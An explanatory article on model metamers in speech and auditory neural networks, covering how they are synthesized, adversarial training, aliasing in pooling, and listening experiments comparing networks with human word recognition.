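# Model metamers and adversarial robustness in auditory and speech networks

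## What a model metamer is and what it can show

Model metamers are synthetic sounds or images that a neural network represents almost exactly as it does natural ones. People usually cannot recognize metamers built from the late stages of speech-recognition networks. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to small, deliberately misleading changes in its input, makes many of these metamers easier to recognize, but they remain harder to recognize than natural speech.

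*Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (Feather, Durango and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for both sounds and images. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) then applied it to a wide range of networks, including adversarially trained ones. Both papers were motivated by neuroscience, where networks that learn to recognize words or objects have become the leading models of hearing and sight, and researchers use them as stand-ins for people. In *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* (2025), for instance, networks learn to recognize words in noise from auditory-nerve signals, with or without an implant. But a network and a listener can agree on nearly every ordinary recording and still discard different information, and metamers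 let people hear what the network discards.

### Metamers in color and in sound textures

The word "metamer" comes from color science. A light has a spectrum, which is the amount of energy at each wavelength. The eye reduces this spectrum to three numbers because it has three types of cone, the receptor cells that work in daylight. More than 150 years ago, James Clerk Maxwell had people adjust the intensities of three lights until the mixture matched daylight. *Deriving the cone fundamentals* (Wandell, Goossens and Brainard, 2024) revisits this experiment. Maxwell also noticed that two matching lights could stop matching when viewed through a colored filter. This could not happen if the lights were physically the same, so they were metamers, which are physically different lights that look identical.

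The algebra is short. Sample the spectrum every 5 nanometers from 380 to 780, and a light becomes a list $e$ of 81 numbers. Put the eye's three sensitivity curves in the columns of a matrix $C$. Two lights seen in the same setting look alike when

$$C^{\top} e_1 = C^{\top} e_2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad C^{\top}(e_1 - e_2) = 0.$$

Three equations constrain 81 numbers, so a spectrum can change in 78 independent directions without changing its color. Each direction is an invariance, a difference between inputs that a system discards by giving both the same representation.

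Sound textures, such as rain, applause or a swarm of insects, are a similar case in hearing. They arise from many small, similar events. McDermott and Simoncelli (2011), in *Sound Texture Perception via Statistics of the Auditory Periphery*, measured time averages of real recordings, such as how much the level varies in each frequency band and how strongly the bands vary together. They then reshaped random noise until it had the same averages. Listeners rated the realism of the results from 1 to 7. Synthetic swamp insects scored 6.57, but synthetic English speech scored 1.20, the lowest rating in the set, even though both matched the averages of their recordings.

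So people seem to keep the averages of a swarm's sound and lose the details, while a voice depends on details that the averages omit. McDermott, Schemitsch and Simoncelli (2013) tested this more directly in *Summary statistics in auditory perception*. Listeners heard three excerpts, two of them identical and the third from a different moment of the same texture, and picked the odd one out. They did well with short excerpts but got worse as the excerpts grew longer, even though longer excerpts contain more differences. As the excerpts lengthen, their averages converge, and listeners can no longer access the details that would distinguish them. When the excerpts were of a single person speaking German, which the listeners didn't know, performance improved with length. A model of speech recognition that discarded temporal detail the way people do for rain would therefore be a bad model of how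 they hear words.

### Stages and what they discard

The networks in these experiments are feedforward, meaning that each operation takes only the output of the one before it. A stage is a layer or block whose activations, the numbers the network has computed by that point, an experimenter can read out. Write $f_k(x)$ for the activations that a sound $x$ produces at stage $k$, and $g$ for the operation that follows. Then $f_{k+1}(x) = g(f_k(x))$, so two sounds with the same activations at stage $k$ have the same activations at every later stage, including the one that produces the answer. For example, a stage that squares its input turns both 3 and −3 into 9, and the original sign cannot be recovered from the 9 alone.

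To make a model metamer, the experimenter chooses a natural recording, called the reference sound, and a stage of the network. A computer then adjusts random noise step by step until its activations at that stage nearly match those of the reference. Activations at earlier stages can still differ. Since a feedforward network can't recover information it has discarded, the set of metamers for a given reference can only stay the same or grow from one stage to the next. Early-stage metamers usually have little room to differ from the reference, so they sound close to it. Metamers from late stages can differ much more, and they show what kinds of sound the network represents as equivalent to the reference.

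A system that recognizes words needs some invariance, because it has to give the same answer when a word is spoken by different talkers or with different intonations. Invariance is a defect only if the network discards differences that human word recognition keeps.

Both speech networks in the 2023 study, CochResNet50 and CochCNN9, begin with a fixed cochleagram, a picture of sound energy over time and frequency, computed with filters modeled on the human ear. In McDermott and Simoncelli's version, a bank of 30 filters splits the waveform into frequency bands, narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones. The next step extracts each band's envelope, the comparatively slow rise and fall of its level, and compresses it so that differences between loud sounds count for less, as they do in the cochlea. The envelopes, stacked by frequency, form the cochleagram. McDermott and Simoncelli note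 that researchers can use such envelopes to rebuild a sound that listeners cannot tell from the original. So if a metamer from a late stage sounds like noise, the information was probably lost after the cochleagram, in the part of the network that learned from data. That part is a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across the cochleagram and repeats the operation on its own output.

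Feather and colleagues gave networks and people the same task, naming the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Recognizability is the share of metamers that listeners assign to the correct word. Listeners chose from 793 words, so random guessing would be right about 0.13% of the time. The matching image experiments offered only 16 categories, which raises chance to 6.25%, and viewers can beat that even with badly distorted pictures. A given percentage therefore means less for an image than for a word.

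### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Many networks that label ordinary inputs accurately fail on inputs that carry such changes, even when people notice nothing. The standard account of how to train against them comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote the problem as a contest between two optimizations. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads:

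$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta_i \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell_w(x_i + \delta_i,\; y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $w$ denotes the network's adjustable weights. The loss $\ell_w$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Each perturbation $\delta_i$ must come from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible when every input carries the most damaging perturbation allowed.

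Adversarial training alternates between an inner search for a harmful perturbation and an outer step that updates the network's weights. For each training example, the inner search computes how changing each part of the input would affect the loss, then nudges the input in the direction that raises the loss. If the result falls outside the allowed set, the search moves it to the nearest allowed point. After repeating this process, the outer step updates the weights so that the network gives the altered input its original, correct label. The inner search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, though Mądry and colleagues found that restarting it from many random points led to very similar losses. The training does not make a network invulnerable. Adversarial robustness is how much accuracy the network keeps under perturbations of a stated type and size. Their best network for CIFAR10,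 a collection of small photographs, labeled 46% of them correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

The type matters because there is more than one way to measure a small change. Take a waveform with three samples, (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), and two perturbations of it:

| Perturbation | Altered waveform | L2 norm | L∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.2, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.7, 0, 0.3) | 0.35 | 0.20 |

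The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squares, a measure of total energy. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single sample. A limit, written ε, of 0.3 in L2 allows only the first perturbation, while a limit of 0.2 in L∞ allows only the second.

On real clips, the L2 and L∞ measures differ greatly. The networks of Feather and colleagues take 20,000 samples per second, so a two-second clip has 40,000. One network was trained with an L∞ limit of 0.002. A perturbation that used the full 0.002 at every sample would have an L2 norm of 0.4, somewhat below the L2 limit of 0.5 used to train another network. Yet that L2 limit would also permit a change of 0.5 at a single sample, 250 times what the L∞ limit allows. Two networks can therefore both be adversarially trained with perturbations of roughly similar energy but learn to withstand quite different kinds of perturbation.

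### Two opposite ways to fail

Feather and colleagues explain the logic of their test with four sets of stimuli. The sets depend on the choice of a reference sound, such as a recording of someone saying "bird", and a stage of the network.

| Set | Sounds that belong to it |
|---|---|
| Human class | People hear the same word as in the reference |
| Human metamers | People cannot tell the sound from the reference |
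| Model class | The network assigns the same word as to the reference |
| Model metamers | The network's activations at the chosen stage match those for the reference |

The human metamers all lie within the human class, and the model metamers all lie within the model class. But the human sets need not lie within the model sets, or the reverse, and the mismatches come in two kinds. An adversarial example, in the strict sense, is a human metamer that lies outside the model class. The network is too sensitive in this case, because it changes its answer when people hear no difference. An unrecognizable model metamer lies within the model class but outside the human class. Here the network is too invariant, because it gives the same answer even though people no longer hear the word.

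Adversarial vulnerability and unrecognizable metamers are separate failures, and fixing one may not fix the other. A network is robust around the reference if its model class contains all the human metamers, and it passes the metamer test if the human class contains all the model metamers. A network whose final stage always produces the same activations might answer "bird" to everything. No perturbation of a bird recording could fool it, but every sound would be one of its final-stage metamers. Adversarial training expands the model class to include more of the sounds people hear as the same, but the min-max objective does not directly penalize the network for treating noise as speech. Feather and colleagues therefore had to run an experiment to find out whether the training would help with metamers.

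In practice the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ only approximates the human metamers. Mądry and colleagues chose $\mathcal{S}$ for images as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and called for better stand-ins. For sound, a fixed limit on changes to the waveform is a crude proxy, since the same added energy can be inaudible under a loud vowel and easy to hear in a pause.

Researchers also find the two kinds of failure differently. They find adversarial examples by searching for errors. To generate a metamer, they start from noise and adjust it only to match the network's activations, which does not favor sounds people will misjudge. For this reason, MIT News' *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (2019) describes metamers as arguably the more fundamental failure, one that turns up in generic examples rather than contrived ones. The argument is persuasive, but Feather and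 colleagues caution that the optimization may not sample evenly from all of a network's metamers. Uneven sampling could not explain away an unrecognizable metamer, which exists however it was found, but it could distort comparisons between networks if the procedure found one network's strange metamers more readily than another's.

### Why listeners name a word, and what their answers establish

A color scientist would ask whether people can tell a metamer from its reference at all, a stricter test that still suits models of early perception. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* describes images that match a target photograph only in measurements pooled over patches of the visual field. It reports that most viewers looking at the center of the image could not tell it from the target when the patches were small, but could when the patches were larger.

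The strict test, whether listeners can tell a metamer from the original clip, would be unfair to a word-recognition network. Listeners comparing two clips can use anything they hear, including the talker's voice or the pitch, but a network trained only to name words need not preserve those cues. It could capture human word recognition perfectly and still have metamers that sound like a different person. Feather and colleagues therefore gave listeners the network's task of recognizing words. If two sounds are the same to whatever part of human hearing identifies words, people should report the same word for both. This test is more lenient, so failing it is stronger evidence against the network. A listener who cannot recognize the word in a metamer can certainly distinguish it from the clear recording, so the network would have failed the strict test too.

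Passing the test shows much less than failing it. A network must pass to share human invariances, but a stage that copied its input would also pass, since its only metamer would be the reference sound. Such a stage discards nothing, so it does not help explain how people recognize words. Early stages of real networks pass for much the same reason. Passing is informative at late stages, where a metamer can differ audibly from the recording and people may still hear the same word in it. Even there, a network could still pass while lacking many of the invariances that people have. Other measurements are needed to establish that the network can do the task and that its errors resemble human ones.

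If people cannot recognize the metamers generated from a model stage, that stage is not a full account of how people recognize words, but the brain may still compute the same features. For example, the texture experiments give good evidence that human hearing uses time-averaged statistics, yet speech rebuilt from those statistics alone is unrecognizable. The brain evidently uses other measurements as well.

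People might also fail in the same way. Each listener might have invariances that no one else shares, and sounds built to match one person's brain activity might be noise to everyone else. Nobody can check, because making a metamer requires access to a system's internal responses and parameters, which no one has for a human brain. Feather and colleagues answer that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the invariances peculiar to single networks, so a recognition system need not have so many. This is a reasonable argument that such invariances are largely avoidable, but it leaves open whether people have them.

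Another possible explanation for the failures is that the networks discard information that the brain keeps. The brain might represent the word and the talker along independent directions, which would let it recognize a word regardless of who speaks while keeping talkers distinct. No stage would then need to map different talkers saying the same word onto the same activity. Feather and colleagues suggest that training on several tasks at once might encourage such a representation; the networks they tested were each trained on a single task or objective.

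## How a sound metamer is made, checked and played to listeners

To make their 2023 sound metamers, Feather and colleagues started with 400 two-second clips of clean speech from the Wall Street Journal corpus, a standard collection of recordings. Each clip had a different word at its midpoint. They rejected any clip whose first or last quarter-second was more than 20 decibels quieter than the whole clip, because listeners need to hear where a clip begins and ends to tell which word is in the middle.

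### From faint noise to a matching sound

The search for a metamer begins with very faint white noise, a waveform whose samples are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of $10^{-7}$. Feather and colleagues chose this starting point to sample a network's metamers as broadly as possible without favoring any particular word. During the search, only the waveform changes, while the network's weights stay fixed.

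At each step, a computer runs the waveform through the cochleagram and the network up to the chosen stage. It then compares the resulting activations $A'$ with the reference sound's activations $A$:

$$L = \frac{\lVert A - A' \rVert}{\lVert A \rVert}$$

The numerator is the L2 norm of the difference between the two lists of activations. Dividing by the size of $A$ makes the error relative, so 0.1 means an error one-tenth the size of the reference's activations, whatever the stage. (Feather and colleagues describe this as a squared error, but their formula has no square. Both versions are smallest at the same waveforms.)

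As in adversarial training, the computer finds how a small change to each of the 40,000 samples would affect the loss, here $L$. It then moves the waveform in the direction that lowers $L$ fastest, which is gradient descent. The waveform can move any distance from where it started. Feather and colleagues ran the search for 24,000 steps. They limited the L2 norm of each step to 1 at first and halved the limit every 3,000 steps, so it was 1/128 for the last 3,000. A single early step could be twice as large as the entire L2 perturbation of 0.5 that they used to train one of their robust networks. Their 2019 version of the procedure used different settings.

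Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and a common operation called a ReLU often removes it. A ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit's activation for the reference is 3, but the starting noise gives its ReLU an input of −2. The output is 0, which is 3 too low. Raising the input to −1.9 would bring it closer to the 3 it needs, but the output would still be 0, so the calculated slope is zero and gives the search no direction. The starting noise leaves many units stuck like this, and Feather and colleagues found it hard to match activations taken right after a ReLU. When they matched such activations, they set that ReLU's slope to 1 everywhere in the gradient calculation, which lets the search raise the unit's input until it turns positive. ReLUs at other stages kept their ordinary slopes. The activations still came from the real ReLU, so the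 criterion for a match stayed the same.

CochResNet50 has residual connections, which carry a signal around a group of operations and add it back in afterward. A metamer that matched the reference in only one branch could still differ from it in the other branch and in everything after the two rejoined. Feather and colleagues therefore matched activations only at points where all the branches had come together.

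### When a match is good enough

The activations of a metamer approach those of the reference but never equal them exactly, so Feather and colleagues needed a rule for which results to accept. They scored each match in three ways. Spearman's ρ compares the rank order of the activations, and Pearson's R² measures how well a straight line relates one set to the other. The signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, compares the size of the reference's activations with the size of the error:

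$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum x^2}{\sum (x-y)^2}$$

Here $x$ stands for the reference's activations and $y$ for the metamer's. For example, a stage with only two units might have activations of (3, 4) for the reference and (3, 3.5) for the metamer. The reference's activations have an L2 norm of 5 and the error has a norm of 0.5, so $L$ is 0.1. The signal-to-noise ratio is $10 \log_{10}(25/0.25)$, or 20 dB. The ratio is the loss expressed in decibels with the sign reversed, since $\mathrm{SNR} = -20 \log_{10} L$. Cutting $L$ to 0.01 would raise the ratio to 40 dB.

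The correlations can miss errors that the ratio catches. If the reference's activations are (1, 2, 3) and the candidate's are (2, 4, 6), both correlations are perfect, but the error is as large as the signal, so the ratio is 0 dB.

The threshold for a high score depends on the stage. If many units respond strongly to every sound, even two unrelated clips will have well-correlated activations. Feather and colleagues therefore drew 1,000,000 random pairs from the training data and computed the same three scores for each pair, which gave them a null distribution of the scores produced by chance. They kept a metamer only if it fell outside this distribution on all three measures and the network assigned it the same word as the reference, out of 794 labels (the 793 words and a "null" label). Very few sounds met the first condition but failed the second.

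In practice, the matches were much better than those between random pairs of clips, which was all the rule required, and the correlations were typically close to 1. Feather and colleagues also checked whether worse matches explained poor recognition. For the image networks, they reported that the remaining variation in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognize. The same search produces recognizable sounds when it matches early stages, so the search alone doesn't make speech unrecognizable.

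This is good evidence that imperfect matching is not the main problem, but it doesn't rule out some effect. Large activations dominate the loss, so a few weakly active units could carry information about the word and remain poorly matched even when the overall scores are excellent. This concern is limited because the network must still name the right word, so the metamer must preserve whatever the network needs to identify it.

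A close match between activations also doesn't require the waveforms to be similar. For example, a unit that adds two samples together has an activation of 0.3 for a reference of (0.5, −0.2). It has the same activation for (−5, 5.3), which is far louder and has the opposite signs. The loss is therefore zero, and the two sounds are metamers for this unit.

### The listening test

Feather and colleagues recruited their listeners through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Online listeners may have bad headphones, noisy rooms or little interest in the task, so the researchers screened them heavily:

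| Point in the process | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Took a six-trial test for headphone use | 377 |
| Got at least five of the six right | 224 |
| Passed a 12-clip trial run and chose to continue | 154 |
| Entered the analysis | 120 |

People first practiced on ten natural clips and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did a trial run of 12 clips, a mix of natural clips and metamers, without feedback. To pass, they had to get at least five right, which was the lowest score among 16 people who had heard the same clips in the laboratory.

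In the main task, as listeners typed their answers, matching words from the list of 793 appeared, and they could continue only after entering a word from the list. The clips were interspersed with 16 catch trials, each a single word played on its own. Feather and colleagues excluded the eight people who missed more than one of these. Another 23 quit early and three reported hearing loss, which left 120 listeners, 20 in each of six experiments.

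No listener heard the same clip twice, even in different versions, because someone who had heard the natural version could recognize its rhythm in a metamer and remember the answer. The researchers randomly divided the 400 clips among the conditions, each of which was either natural speech or metamers from one stage of one network. (An experiment on an older, hand-designed model of hearing used only 200 clips.) With this design, each person contributes little to any one condition. The largest experiment had 49 conditions, so each of its 20 listeners heard about eight clips per condition, which gave about 160 answers per condition in total. That is enough to detect large differences between networks but not subtle ones. In a pilot with 14 listeners, the smallest difference of interest was large enough that an experiment with 12 listeners would have had a 95% chance of detecting it at the 1%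 significance level.

To compare networks and listeners on identical sounds, Feather and colleagues also gave each network the metamers that each listener had heard. They had already discarded any metamer that the network labeled differently from its reference, so the network's accuracy was high by design and only the human scores were in doubt. Many human scores were close to 0% or 100%, which violates the assumptions of a standard analysis of variance, so the researchers tested significance by shuffling the data labels 10,000 times and counting how often the shuffled data produced an effect as large as the real one.

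Online testing is unlikely to explain the listeners' low scores on late-stage metamers. On natural speech, they did about as well as laboratory listeners, who had scored 86% on the same task with different clips. Poor equipment would also have hurt recognition of natural speech and early-stage metamers, but scores fell sharply only for late stages, even though each person heard all the stages of a network in random order. If anything, the screening favored the networks, because it excluded people who did badly on a trial run that included metamers. Those who remained were probably better than average at making out strange speech.

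Metamers might also lack the surrounding words that people normally use to work out an unclear one, because a network trained only to name the middle word may not preserve its neighbors. But the catch trials offered no context either, and everyone in the analysis identified at least 15 of the 16. Losing context would not make a clear word sound like noise, though it might make an unclear one harder to identify.

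### Which metamers the search finds

Each search returns only one of a network's many metamers for a reference. The unit that adds two samples shows how the sampling can be uneven, a possibility that Feather and colleagues concede. If the unit's output is too low, raising either sample helps equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount. The difference between the samples never changes:

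| Starting samples | Samples after matching | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, −0.02) | (0.165, 0.135) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| (1, −1) | (1.15, −0.85) | 0.3 | 2 |
| (0.5, −0.2), the reference itself | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three results are exact metamers, but each keeps the difference between samples that it started with. A search that always begins with faint noise will find only samples that are nearly equal, so it will never find (−5, 5.3). Someone who looked only at its results might conclude that the unit is sensitive to the difference between samples, when the unit ignores it.

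In deep networks, the effect of the starting point is harder to predict. The noise people hear in late-stage metamers is probably not just the original noise left in place. Over 40,000 samples, the starting noise has an L2 norm of about 0.00002, and one full-sized early step is 50,000 times larger, so almost all the energy in the finished sound must come from the search. Feather and colleagues also generated image metamers from different samples of noise, and the late-stage ones again looked like noise. They also tried different optimization strategies on an image network, which changed the metamers' appearance somewhat, but people still recognized few of them.

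Starting the search from noise introduces less bias than the obvious alternatives. A search that started from the reference sound would stop immediately and return the reference itself. One that started from a recording of another word might end with a sound that people still hear as that other word. This would resemble a known type of adversarial attack, which slightly alters an image of one object until the network's activations match those for a different object. Feather and colleagues also avoided constraints that push the search toward natural-sounding results, such as the smoothness penalties common in work on images, because those constraints, rather than the network, might then make a metamer recognizable.

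Broderick, Herrera-Esposito and colleagues, in *Biasing optimization to find more informative model metamers* (2026), argue for using penalties for the opposite purpose, to find metamers that the standard search misses. Their example is a simple model of early vision whose one filter responds to medium-scale detail and ignores overall brightness and very fine or coarse patterns. They made pairs of metamers for a photograph of Albert Einstein, starting each image from its own white noise. With the standard search, the two images in a pair looked identical, because people are bad at telling one patch of fine noise from another. The researchers then added a penalty that rewarded differences within the pair. One image then had a darker face than the other, or a bold diagonal grating across it, depending on which difference they rewarded. The model's responses to both images still matched its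 responses to the photograph. A researcher who used only the standard search would probably have concluded that all the model's metamers look alike.

Their model is much simpler than a speech network, but the result affects how to interpret the listening tests. A recognizable metamer shows only that this search, from this kind of starting point, found a sound that people understand. The network may have many other metamers that people would not understand. So when adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier to recognize, the network may have lost many of the invariances that people lack, or the search may have become less likely to find metamers that reflect those invariances.

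Zanca (2025) reports that image metamers are more recognizable when the search matches several vision networks at once. An image that matches all the networks is also a metamer for each one. Each network therefore has more recognizable metamers than the standard search, which uses only that network, tends to find.

How recognizable a metamer is therefore depends on both the network and the search procedure. Feather and colleagues know of no reason why the search would favor peculiar metamers more for one network than for another, but they acknowledge that they have no obvious way to rule this out. Repeating the listening tests with metamers made from other starting sounds, or with penalties like those of Broderick and colleagues, would at least show whether the ranking of networks depends on the search.

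## The 2019 study of speech networks, aliasing and training task

Feather and colleagues first played metamers of speech networks to listeners in 2019, using a different search from the one in their 2023 study. It started from pink noise, which has more energy at low frequencies than at high ones, at 100,000 times the amplitude of the starting noise used in 2023. It then ran for 15,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each sample. Some of the loud starting noise could survive in the finished sound. But late-stage metamers were also unrecognizable in 2023, when the search started from near silence, so leftover noise is unlikely to be the main reason listeners couldn't recognize them in 2019.

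The 2019 study also varied the design of the network and the task it learned, to find out where the unwanted invariances come from.

### Five networks and sixteen listeners

The training speech came from the Wall Street Journal corpus and from recordings of people reading Wikipedia articles aloud. Each of the 230,357 clips lasted two seconds and had one of 793 words in the middle, and the clips came from 432 speakers. During training, Feather and colleagues shifted the clips in time at random and mixed them with background sounds from AudioSet, a large collection of labeled soundtracks from YouTube videos. The speech ranged from 10 dB weaker than the background, or a tenth of its power, to 10 dB stronger.

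Each mixture has two labels, the word and the type of background sound. An experimenter can therefore change the task without changing the sounds, by training a network to name words, backgrounds or both.

The networks received a cochleagram with 200 values per second in each frequency band. Five convolutional stages processed it, followed by a fully connected stage, in which every unit takes input from every unit before it. The last stage produced the logits, one score for each possible label. The listening test covered five networks:

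| Method of downsampling | Training task |
|---|---|
| Original: max pooling and strided convolution | Words |
| Smoothed pooling, to reduce aliasing | Words |
| Smoothed pooling | Background sounds |
| Smoothed pooling | Words and background sounds |
| Smoothed pooling | None (random weights) |

One network's metamers might be better than another's because the two networks had learned their task to different levels. To prevent this, Feather and colleagues stopped training on words when a network correctly named 57% of the words in a separate set of 40,651 clips. For background sounds, they stopped at an average area under the curve of 0.83. The area under the curve is the probability that a network gives a higher score for a label such as "dog" to a clip that contains a dog than to one that doesn't.

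Sixteen people listened to the metamers, made from 295 clips of clean speech. For each one, they picked the word in the middle of the clip from a list of 587, so guessing would succeed about 0.17% of the time. Each person heard five metamers for every combination of network and stage, which gave 80 answers per combination. If half of those answers were right, the standard error would be about 6 percentage points, so the experiment could detect large differences but not small ones.

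Metamers of the original word network quickly became unrecognizable as the matched stage got deeper. A reviewer of the paper by Feather and colleagues suspected that imperfect matches were the cause, since some had correlations of only about 0.9 and deeper stages seemed harder to match. But the logits were among the easiest activations to match, with median rank correlations above 0.99, and listeners still could not recognize the words in metamers made from them.

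### How downsampling confuses different signals

Convolutional networks shorten their signals between layers, for example by keeping only every second value. This downsampling can distort anything that changes quickly, an effect called aliasing. If the signal is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping the values in odd positions gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which looks like a steady signal. Keeping those in even positions gives 0, 0, 0, 0, which looks like silence. The sampling theorem requires more than two samples for each cycle of a signal's fastest fluctuation, and this signal has only one after downsampling.

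The usual way to prevent aliasing is to smooth the signal before downsampling, which removes fluctuations too fast for the lower sampling rate to capture. Many networks skip this step. For example, a strided convolution computes its output only at regular intervals, such as every second position, which is equivalent to computing it everywhere and discarding the rest.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has the same problem in a less obvious form. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, points out that it consists of two operations. It takes the maximum at every position and then keeps only some of the results. In the table below, the windows are two values wide, and the network keeps every second maximum. The last column shows smoothed pooling instead. It takes a weighted average at every second position, with weights of ½ for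 the value there and ¼ for each neighbor. (The patterns repeat beyond the eight values shown.)

| Signal | Maximum at every position | After max pooling | After smoothed pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

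Max pooling makes the pulses in the middle row a metamer of the steady signal below them. In one band of a cochleagram, these pulses would come 50 times a second, and a listener would easily tell the resulting rough sound from a steady one. But when the same pulses come one step later, as in the top row, max pooling preserves them.

Smoothed pooling keeps both sets of pulses distinct from the steady signal. It still discards information, as any linear operation that turns eight numbers into four must. Here it gives the two sets of pulses the same output, so a delay of one step, or 5 milliseconds, is lost. That delay is much more reasonable to discard when recognizing a word.

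### Metamers from networks with less aliasing

To reduce aliasing, Feather and colleagues replaced max pooling with a weighted average whose weights followed a Hann window, a smooth bump that tapers to zero at both ends. They also replaced each strided convolution with one that computed an output at every position, followed by the same kind of pooling. These changes kept the original downsampling factors.

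Listeners recognized more of the resulting metamers, but still could not recognize those from the deepest stages. Image networks also showed signs of aliasing, as early-stage metamers of two networks with strided convolutions had a visible grid pattern. Feather and colleagues later found that reducing aliasing in an image network helped mainly at intermediate stages.

The improvement in the speech network is good evidence that the way a network downsamples affects what it discards. It is weaker evidence that aliasing specifically was the problem, because the new design also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Taking a maximum discards some differences between inputs even without aliasing. For example, the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.8) have the same maximum but different averages.

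Replacing max pooling with average pooling also affects the search for metamers. Through a maximum, gradient descent directly adjusts only the largest value in each window, so the others may keep the values the starting noise gave them. Through an average, it adjusts every value in the window. Some of the metamers might therefore have become clearer because the search could adjust more of the signal.

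Zhang's design would help separate these explanations because it keeps the maximum but smooths the result before downsampling. *Improving Sound Event Classification by Increasing Shift Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) applies this design to networks that classify everyday sounds, with both fixed and learned filters. A listening test could compare metamers from three otherwise identical speech networks that use ordinary max pooling, Zhang's version and the smoothed average. If the first two did equally badly, aliasing would probably not be the main cause.

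McDermott's laboratory has kept using the smoothed average in later work. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) use it in a network that recognizes environmental sounds, to avoid the aliasing that max pooling produces.

### Why an untrained network did well

Metamers of the network with random weights stayed recognizable through all five convolutional stages and became unrecognizable only at the fully connected stage. At these intermediate stages, they were more recognizable than metamers of networks trained to recognize words.

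This is probably because random filters mix their inputs without discarding much. Suppose a stage receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$. One unit computes $a + 2b$ and another computes $3a - b$. If the outputs are 0.1 and 1.7, then $a$ must be 0.5 and $b$ must be −0.2, so no other input is a metamer. A ReLU would erase any negative output, but a stage with many random filters usually has others that respond to what one filter misses. The fully connected stage can lose a great deal even with random weights, because it combines information from the whole clip into a limited number of units.

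Training can remove the variety among random filters that makes it hard for different inputs to produce the same responses. If only the sum of $a$ and $b$ helps to identify words, both units may come to compute $a + b$, and any two inputs with the same sum then become metamers. Feather and colleagues concluded that training for a task adds invariances, some of which people lack. The untrained network also shows that, once aliasing is reduced, the learned weights rather than the architecture alone make metamers from the convolutional stages unrecognizable.

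Feather and colleagues found it crucial, in the random network, to judge each match against random pairs of clips.

The random network is still not a good model of hearing. It can't recognize the words, and its convolutional stages pass the metamer test largely because they preserve the information in the input, as a perfect copy would.

### Words, background sounds or both

The network trained to recognize words and the one trained to recognize background sounds had the same architecture and received the same mixtures, but metamers of the background network became unrecognizable at earlier stages. This is expected, because words are a distraction when the task is to identify a barking dog behind a voice, and training doesn't reward the network for preserving them. Its poor score shows that it is a bad model of word recognition, but it might still be a good model of how people recognize background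 sounds. Testing that would require metamers of sounds such as dogs and engines, but these metamers came from clean speech.

Feather and colleagues noticed something similar in a few metamers they made from VGGish, a public network for environmental sounds. The speech was already hard to recognize in metamers from one of the network's later convolutional stages. They did not include these sounds in the listening test, so this is only an informal observation.

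The results for the two tasks bear on a broader objection from one of the paper's reviewers, who argued that a network trained for a single task should not be expected to produce metamers that people recognize, because human hearing has to support many tasks. Feather and colleagues also raised the possibility that the failures came from training networks to recognize speech while ignoring everything else. If so, one might have expected that training a network to recognize the background as well would help.

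Training on a second task did no harm, but Feather and colleagues did not report that it helped, and metamers from the deepest stages remained unrecognizable. This counts against the idea that any second task will bring a network closer to human hearing. It is weaker evidence about training on many tasks, or on tasks more closely related to speech, such as identifying the talker.

Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023), from the same laboratory, extended this work in *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*. They trained networks on the 2019 mixtures to recognize words, speakers, background sounds or all three. Networks trained on several tasks gave the best overall predictions of activity in the auditory cortex. This doesn't show that people can recognize their metamers more easily, because a network can predict brain activity well and still have invariances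 that people lack.

### Playing one network's metamers to another

Feather and colleagues also tested a word-trained network on metamers made from other networks with the same architecture. If two networks discard the same information, each should recognize the words in the other's metamers.

Networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights generally recognized each other's metamers. Metamers from the network trained on both words and background sounds transferred only slightly less well. But metamers did not transfer between the word network and the background network, so the training task affected transfer much more than the starting weights did.

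The trained word network did poorly on metamers of the untrained network, even though people understood those from the untrained network's convolutional stages. These sounds must have kept enough of the speech for people to understand while changing something that the trained network relied on. The trained network was too sensitive to this change, whereas its own metamers show that it is not sensitive enough to others.

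The reviewer suspected that one person's metamers might be noise to everyone else, since networks often failed on each other's metamers. Even image networks with the same architecture and training images often failed on each other's late-stage metamers if they had started from different seeds. But speech networks started from different seeds could recognize each other's metamers even when people could not, so at least some of their unwanted invariances came from their shared design and training. People also share much of their anatomy and experience of speech, which makes it less obvious that one person's metamers would be noise to another. The speech results can't settle the matter, because nobody can make metamers for an individual person.

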